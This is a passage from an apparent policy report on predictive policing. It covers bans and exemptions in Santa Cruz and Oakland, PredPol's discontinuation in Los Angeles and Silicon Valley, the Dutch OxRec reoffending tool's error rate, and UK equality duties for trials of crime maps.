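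Whether a forecasting system qualifies for the exception to Santa Cruz's ban could depend entirely on the choice of measure. Under the *Surveillance technology ordinance* (2020), the council can approve a system if it finds that the technology meets peer-reviewed research standards, protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". The ordinance does not define bias, so the original forecast for A and B could pass if the council used the crime benchmark or compared precision, but would fail if the council required demographic parity.

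People on both sides of the dispute could therefore welcome the ordinance. MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, supported it and said his software met the conditions. Matt Cagle, a lawyer for the ACLU of Northern California, called the ban "ironclad".

Oakland followed in January 2021, when its council unanimously banned place-based and person-based forecasting, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) justifies the ban by saying that forecasting software uses arrest data shaped by racist policing and is therefore more likely to predict crime in minority neighbourhoods. It adds that these tools lead to unequal arrest rates.

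The ban does not quite match that reasoning. It covers software trained only on victims' reports, although the stated objection is to arrest data. It also exempts software that only maps past crime, so an Oakland commander can still use a hot-spot map to send officers to the same streets. In the Baltimore simulation, one such map usually produced a wider racial gap in patrols than PredPol did. Judging each method by the patrols it produced would have given Oakland's council reason to restrict some maps too.

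In a memo dated 15 April 2020, Los Angeles police chief Michel Moore ended the use of PredPol because of the pandemic's effect on the city's finances. BuzzFeed News reported that he did not give activists' concerns as the reason. Moore said that continuing would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that he preferred to spend the money on more central activities, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020).

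If the decision was based purely on cost, no fairness measure would have changed it, but good evidence that PredPol prevented crime might have. A year earlier, the city's inspector general had been unable to determine whether the software prevented crime. Activists had campaigned against it for two years, so cost may not have been the only consideration.

Palo Alto and Mountain View, in California's Silicon Valley, dropped the software because police leaders were not seeing results, according to Good Times. Their complaint was about effectiveness, which is different from accuracy. A perfect forecast will not reduce crime if officers ignore it, and crime can fall while police are using a poor one. During Santa Cruz's six-month pilot, burglaries were 11 percent lower than in the previous six months but only 4 percent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and neither comparison shows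 what would have happened without the software. Comparing errors by race would not have helped these departments decide whether the software was worth paying for.

Inaccuracy was one stated reason the Dutch justice ministry recently intervened over a person-based tool. The probation service was using OxRec, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. At that rate, it would misjudge about 11,000 cases a year. The investigators also found outdated data, breaches of privacy law and a risk of discrimination. Comparing error rates by group would have helped them assess the risk of discrimination, but the overall error rate was already a reason to act.

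The British government's planned crime map would expand the use of place-based forecasting. Police forces that test the map must consider equality before they have the results. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal ruled that the equality duty applies to trials as it does to other policies, and that gathering the relevant information may be even more important before or during a trial. A force should therefore find out which neighbourhoods the map is likely to flag, and what crime its records may be missing there, before patrols begin.
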